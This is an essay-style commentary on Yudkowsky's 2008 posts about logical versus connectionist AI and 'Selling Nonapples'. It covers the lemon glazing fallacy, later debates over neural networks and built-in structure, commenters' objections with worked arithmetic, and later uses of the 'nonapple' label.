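On 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky discussed neural networks in "Logical or Connectionist AI?". People outside the field often asked him whether he built neural networks or expert systems, as if these were the only possibilities. He thought this showed how well somebody had marketed neural networks.

Yudkowsky first describes what neural networks are. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and classified the input by whether the total was positive or negative. It could learn only categories that a flat boundary separates. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that it could not learn "exactly one of these two inputs is on". Adding layers helps only if they are nonlinear, because layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to a single layer. Researchers then needed a way to train nonlinear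 layers. Backpropagation, which Yudkowsky dates to 1974, works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Gradient descent, which CES also used, can then adjust all the weights.

Neural networks are a specific method, which Yudkowsky describes as a system with adjustable continuous parameters that improves by following a gradient. He complains that their promoters "left out the math" and sold them on what they were not, as a flexible, decentralised revolt against the rigid order of logic.

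He calls the reasoning behind such campaigns the Lemon Glazing Fallacy. His example is the argument that an AI with a delicious lemon glazing will work because all previous AI systems lacked one and failed to achieve real intelligence. The mistake is to treat a rival's failure as evidence for whatever the rival lacked. The argument sounds plausible only when people believe there are just two options. If AI technique 283 fails, nobody takes that as a reason to adopt technique 420, because there are thousands of others. But if the choice seems to be between 420 and everything else, every failure elsewhere seems to count in favour of 420.

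A baker would know exactly what to buy for lemon glazing, so it is not a nonapple. The mistake is treating the failure of other approaches as evidence for it, as in "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence". Someone who argues that because logical AI has failed, the answer must be "non-logical" AI makes this mistake and also defines an approach by what it rejects.

To show that the two camps do not cover the field, Yudkowsky describes a legged robot that learned to run in about a minute. It used a network of about twenty neurons that its builders based on detailed study of biology. Each neuron had its own name and equation, so the system was neither a logical database nor much like a network trained by backpropagation. Bayesian networks also fit neither camp.

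One commenter defended the division as a description of a cultural split. The commenter argued that logical AI was never a single method, since its researchers were already exploring nonmonotonic systems in the 1970s, but that they did not learn continuous mathematics and did not want it in their papers. This is a fair point about the history and may help explain why backpropagation took so long, but it does not justify inferring one side's success from the other's failure.

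Minsky (1991), in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, rejected both camps and wanted systems with diverse components, some connectionist and some symbolic. Yudkowsky scorns such hybrids because they still take the two camps as the starting point. "Hybrid" is a vague plan until somebody decides what each component does and how the components communicate. A mixture can then be a good design, as the self-driving car Stanley shows with its learned camera model and hand-written speed rules.

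### Yudkowsky's scepticism about neural networks

Neural networks went on to produce the most capable AI systems in the world, and readers now disagree about what Yudkowsky was saying in 2008. On one reading, he was attacking a bad argument and not the technology. He wrote that backpropagation works well on a wide class of real problems. When he remarked that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, he added that he did not think this fact licensed any particular conclusion. Nor was he championing the other side, because in the same essay he predicted that traditional logical AI would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. (A critic who remembered him favouring symbolic AI around 2015 or 2016 later marked that memory as unreliable.)

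On the other reading, Yudkowsky also doubted that neural networks would get very far. He told a commenter that he was "no fan of neurons", and the essay's tone is dismissive throughout. In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, Collier writes that Yudkowsky was highly sceptical of neural networks for years, like most AI researchers at the time, and credits him with admitting the mistake. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky agreed that his intuition had been wrong and said GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected from stacking more layers of transformers, the network design behind today's language models.

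Both readings are right, because they concern different claims. His criticism of the fallacy still holds, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but his forecast was wrong. He also focused mostly on the weakest case for neural networks. A better one, already available in 2008, was that human brains are intelligent networks of neurons, so some network of this general kind can work. Yudkowsky answered that sharing one feature with the brain does not guarantee sharing its abilities. This is true, and a very wide network with no other plan behind it would have failed, but the brain was still a positive reason for optimism about neural networks, and lemon glazing had no comparable support.

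### Learning and built-in structure

The success of neural networks raises a harder problem for *Selling Nonapples*, where Yudkowsky credits CES with saving work by adding structure. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that methods that build in a lot of human knowledge tend to lose in the long run to general methods that can use more computing power, such as search and learning. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers who built in their own understanding of the problem made progress at first, then stalled and were overtaken.

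In a 2020 experiment at Google, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks, whose design assumes that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. With about a million training images, the transformers did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million, the transformers matched or beat the convolutional networks. The built-in assumption became less valuable as the data increased, which is what one would expect from the trade-off Yudkowsky calls inductive bias.

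This weakens one part of his argument. He assumed that if an architecture leaves a vast space of possible programs, the programmer has to narrow it by hand. Training can now do much of that work by setting billions of weights that no programmer could choose individually. CES did this on a small scale when it filled gaps in the code from examples. But "not hand-coded" would still be a nonapple. The people who train a language model have to choose an architecture, a measure of error, a method for reducing it and a body of data. These choices specify very precisely how training will search for weights, but not which weights it will find.

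Rodney Brooks, whose robots Yudkowsky had criticised for lacking structure, defended built-in structure against Sutton. In "A Better Lesson" (2019), he pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to handle objects in different positions, and that they were still using their ingenuity, now to design networks.

Language models have since made it harder to say what counts as built in. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that they use enormous computing power, as his essay recommends, but are also a way of building in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied the following month that animals do not start from nothing either. Evolution equips a zebra to run within hours of birth, and Karpathy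 regards training on human text as a crude substitute for that inheritance.

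## When ruling something out is useful, and how the phrase has been used

Scott Alexander, posting as Yvain, objected in the comments on *Selling Nonapples* that the 1,000-design example gave every design equal weight. He argued that people start with whatever looks most promising, so it can be very useful to learn that it won't work.

Alexander said he knew nothing about the particular architectures, but he defended nonapples in general for cases where people keep returning to an attractive but useless option. He gave the example of religious beliefs, which in his view occupy a tiny part of the space of possible beliefs, though a person could spend a lifetime searching there and get nowhere. "Be atheist!" rules out only that tiny part, but it may still be the most important advice the person ever gets. He also compared the situation to starting a mile-long journey stuck in a ditch, when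 climbing the ten metres to the top takes most of the effort. He argued that people who hear "not X" think about the problem again without that option, rather than scattering evenly over everything else.

### How much a rejection can save

Suppose that 90% of attempts at a problem use X, which never succeeds, and that 1 in 100 of the other attempts succeeds. Only a tenth of all attempts can succeed, so one success takes 1,000 attempts on average. If everyone abandons X and spreads the effort over the other options in the same proportions as before, it takes 100. In the earlier example, "avoid X" gave 0.015 bits of guidance. Here it rules out 90% of what people would have tried, so it gives log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits.

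Now suppose that only 1 in a million of the attempts that don't use X succeeds. Abandoning X cuts the expected number of attempts from 10 million to 1 million, the same tenfold improvement. But nobody can build a million robots to find one that works, so the designers still need a positive idea. An idea that raised the success rate outside X to 1 in 100 would cut the expected number of attempts to 100, a further reduction by a factor of 10,000.

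If a share *q* of attempts goes to a useless option and the rest succeed at a rate *p*, the expected number of attempts needed for a success is 1/((1 − *q*)*p*). Rejecting the useless option reduces this to 1/*p*. The rejection helps most when *q* is close to 1, and it is enough by itself only when *p* is fairly high. Alexander included this second condition by claiming only that "sell nonapples" might be most of the solution if the problem is easy once people stop trying to sell apples.

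The rejection also has to be correct. If X succeeded once in 50 attempts, abandoning it would raise the expected number of attempts from about 53 to 100. This limits how far Alexander's argument supports Brooks. In the mid-1980s, a warning against world models and planners could have redirected a lot of effort, but Stanley's victory showed that these methods were not a dead end.

### When a negation ends the search

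Alexander assumed that people who give up on X keep searching. Another commenter replied that a nonapple can be a "semantic stopsign", Yudkowsky's term for a phrase that people accept as an answer even though it explains nothing. The commenter wrote that looking for marketable nonapples might be a good idea, but that nobody can sell nonapples in general. A person who leaves the trap might find the problem easier or end up much worse off.

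Suppose 100 teams each make one attempt a year. Ninety work on X, which cannot succeed, and each of the other ten has a 1 in 100 chance of success per attempt. The first success should take about ten years. If the 90 teams move to other options, it should take about one. If they declare that the answer is "non-X" and stop there, it will still take about ten years, and if the other ten teams also settle for that answer, nobody will succeed. The wagon-worker in Yudkowsky's parable has likewise stopped at "non-X".

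Yudkowsky called Alexander's objection "a fair point" but conceded only part of it. He wrote that a person whose head is full of specific bad beliefs can act on "Be atheist!" in a way that nobody can act on "sell nonapples!" The two differ because someone can drop a belief without replacing it, whereas a merchant who stops selling apples has nothing left to sell.

The concession is too narrow, though, because Alexander's argument also covers people who need a replacement and can easily find one. If an iron dealer is next to the wagon yard, "stop using wood" may be all the advice the workers need. Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest when good alternatives are rare, and he had good reason to think they were rare in AI.

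A different commenter thought Yudkowsky was wrong about which of the two design spaces was larger. The commenter argued that Brooks was imitating living organisms, the only existing proof that higher intelligence is possible, while the supporters of logic were trying to create intelligence from nothing. "Like an animal" is a positive description, and a much narrower one than "no central model". But it doesn't clearly support Brooks's design because, as another reader pointed out, almost every animal more complex than a worm has a brain, and brains evolved separately in insects and their relatives, in octopuses and their relatives, and in vertebrates.

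### The nonwood-wagon shop

Negative labels can also help people choose among things that already exist. One commenter imagined a town with five wagon shops, one of which specialises in nonwood wagons. Its wagons work, but they are generally the worst in town. A wagon designer who has time to visit only two shops for inspiration might well make that one of them, and would be glad to find all the unusual designs together rather than scattered among shops that sort wagons by number of spokes.

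Someone objected that there is no nonwood shop, only an iron shop, a corn shop and a water shop, and that of these materials only iron is much use for making a wagon. The first commenter answered that the shop in the example sold finished wagons, which corresponds to looking at unconventional AI projects. The commenter said that buying "nonwood" as a raw material would be more like writing an AI from scratch in machine code.

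The answer is a good one because every wagon in the shop is made of something, so its builder has already made the choices that the wagon-worker avoids. "Nonwood" then sorts a short list of finished designs that the visitor can inspect. But the commenter added that the label would work only "until metal is the new wood", since a nonwood shop would then stock most of the wagons in town.

A later reader found the idea of selling nonapples funny after seeing a picture of "nonaspirin". In American pharmacies, a "non-aspirin pain reliever" is usually acetaminophen (paracetamol). People who must avoid aspirin can learn what they most need to know from the name, and the bottle contains one particular drug.

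The comments also include a parody of Yudkowsky's position. A vendor complains that selling apples from wooden carts isn't making enough money, and a colleague suggests selling nonapples from nonwood carts. The vendor finds this so silly that he decides to go on selling "non-nonapples". He makes the same mistake as in the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, treating the weakness of one proposal as support for its rival. His colleague's suggestion is useless as a plan, but selling apples still isn't making enough money.

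### Policies and economic theories

Yudkowsky ends the essay by extending its moral from AI architectures to policies. Many policies, he writes, are not really policies: "They aren't choices. They're just protests." One reader applied this to elections, joking that voters demand nonapples whenever the governing Apple party fails. Rejecting the government would be a nonapple in a street protest that had no candidate, but an election usually offers a specific alternative. In a two-party contest, a vote against one party is a vote for the other.

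Robin Hanson, an economist who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, commented that economists "have to face this in spades". He wrote that many people say standard economics has failed and that the solution is to do the opposite, with "non-equilibrium" instead of equilibrium, "non-selfish" instead of selfish and "non-individual" instead of individual. Yudkowsky added the comment to his post and concluded that selling nonapples was a common way for iconoclasts to go wrong.

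A label that only rules something out, such as "non-selfish", can tell a reader very little. An economist who drops the assumption that people care only about themselves could assume instead that they want to help others or that they will pay to hurt them, and these two assumptions lead to opposite predictions about behaviour.

In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested that programming makes the problem unusually easy to see, because a programmer who removes structure has to put some back before the program will run. He thought that someone who merely advocates "non-equilibrium economics", without saying which kind of disequilibrium, deserves much stronger criticism than Brooks, who at least wrote working programs.

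A later commenter objected that behavioural economists do offer specific replacements, such as hyperbolic discounting instead of merely "nonexponential" discounting, and models in which people's altruism depends on distance. The commenter added that it was unfair to expect a new paradigm to achieve in ten years what the old one had done in 200.

Hyperbolic discounting illustrates the difference between rejecting a model and proposing one. In the standard exponential model, each month of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. A person who prefers $100 now to $110 next month will therefore also prefer $100 in twelve months to $110 in thirteen. In a simple hyperbolic model, a reward *A* after *t* months is worth *A*/(1 + *kt*), where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.2, $110 next month is worth 110/1.2, or about $92 today, so the person takes the $100 now. But $100 in twelve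 months is worth about $29 today and $110 in thirteen months about $31, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. The model predicts that people will make patient plans and then abandon them, which an experimenter can test. Calling discounting "nonexponential" doesn't predict this, because the term also covers the reverse pattern and countless others.

Other readers agreed about behavioural economics but thought Hanson was describing a different group of critics. One reader named Austrian economists, who are sceptical of mathematical models, and some social scientists from outside economics. In that reader's view, these critics often complain about the assumptions of rationality and equilibrium without offering much in their place. Some Austrians even criticise the behavioural economists.

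Alexander argues that showing a theory fails is useful even if the critic has no better theory, especially if most economists are relying on it. Yudkowsky's complaint applies only when the critic presents the failure as if it were the new theory. Readers sometimes miss this limit. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Selling Nonapples* reposted a summary from LessWrong's wiki, which says that anyone who claims something isn't working must, in most cases, "specify a new thing that you think could work". Yudkowsky does not ask that much. A worker who reports that the wagon keeps catching fire has said something important, even if he has no idea what to build it from.

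LessWrong's wiki entry *Nonapples* has a similar problem. Its example is someone who says, "We don't need war, we need non-violent conflict resolution." The entry objects that this describes every conceivable way of resolving conflict without violence, most of which would not work. The objection is fair if the speaker is offering a method for settling a particular dispute. But a prohibition can be a complete policy when doing nothing is an acceptable way to comply with it. A government can obey "do not invade" straight away, just as a believer can give up a belief.

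### Later uses of the phrase

The phrase has rarely appeared outside LessWrong and the sites that copy its content. GreaterWrong's copy of *Selling Nonapples* lists 39 posts and comments that link to the essay. Of these, 23 date from 2009 to 2012 and only six from after 2015. The latest is a comment from September 2022.

In one of the more careful uses of the phrase, Bostock (2021) asked in *The Reductionist Trap* whether "non-reductionism" in biology is a nonapple. Biologists who want to understand the microbes in soil or in the gut usually try to grow each kind separately. This often fails, because many microbes behave differently alone or need a nutrient that only another, unidentified microbe makes. People then say that reductionism has failed and that scientists should study whole systems. Bostock objected that reductionism at least gives scientists a next step, which is to break the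 system into parts and study those.

But biologists also have a specific method for studying the whole system. They can mix all the microbes together and sequence all their genomes at once. In theory this reveals every chemical process in the community, though not which microbe carries out which process. Bostock therefore argued that non-reductionism was not a nonapple in this case.

The commenter Slider disagreed, arguing that a listener can work out what "non-hammer" means only by knowing what else is in the toolbox. Someone who owns a hammer and a sickle could take it to mean a sickle, while someone who owns a hammer and a saw could take it to mean a saw. A positive name avoids this confusion. Bostock accepted the argument and decided that the mistake had been to equate "holistic" with "non-reductionist". Holistic methods are well developed, but "non-reductionist" doesn't identify them.

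About four years later, Donald Hobson partly defended the negative label. He agreed that non-reductionism is a nonapple, since there are many ways to understand a system without taking it apart. But he thought "non-apple" is a useful category in a shop where more than half the sales are apples. The arithmetic supports him. If apples make up 60% of sales, learning that a customer bought something else provides about 1.3 bits of information, compared with about 0.7 for learning that the customer bought apples. The shopkeeper still can't tell from the label "non-apples" which products to restock.

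Some readers have applied the term "nonapple" to names that contain no negation. In 2020, a LessWrong user asked for a sceptical introduction to complexity science, having read that it studies complex systems as wholes and not by reductionism. One reply called "complex systems" a nonapple. Its writer accepted that people did real work under that name but saw nothing that unified it. A kinder reply described the field as a collection of mostly unrelated mathematical topics, such as chaos and networks, whose results were almost always technically correct and whose researchers hoped for a general theory they had not yet found.

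That makes complexity science more like the nonwood-wagon shop than like nonwood. In *On Complexity Science* (2024), Garrett Baker imagines a conversation with a spokesperson for the field. The spokesperson admits that the field's claims usually amount to saying that something is hard to predict, but cites an index of economic complexity that has supposedly predicted growth better than any other measure. If the index is that good, economists can use it whether or not the field has a unifying theory.

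Supporters of an idea can also answer the charge by describing the idea without mentioning its rival. *Outline of Metarationality* responds to a request to explain "postrationality", a movement that grew out of the LessWrong community, without relying on how it differs from rationality, though its opening statement does not use the word "nonapple". The post argues that nobody can establish a standard of truth without circular reasoning, so people have to choose one by how well it serves their purposes. One commenter objected that people cannot know what is useful without knowing what is true. The objection may be right, but the commenter could raise it only because the post makes a definite claim.

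In June 2022, a comment linking to Yudkowsky's essay appeared in a discussion of whether advanced AI systems would pursue fixed goals. The person who began the discussion asked why so many writers assume they would, given that human goals change. "No fixed goal" leaves the design almost entirely open. Participants suggested very different designs, including a system that is uncertain about what people want and revises its estimate as it learns more, a system with many values whose influence depends on the situation, and a kind of internal market among competing parts. The uncertain system might refuse to take a risky action until it had investigated further, but a system can lack a fixed goal without being that cautious. One participant argued that even a mind whose aims kept shifting would seek most of the things that are useful for almost any aim.
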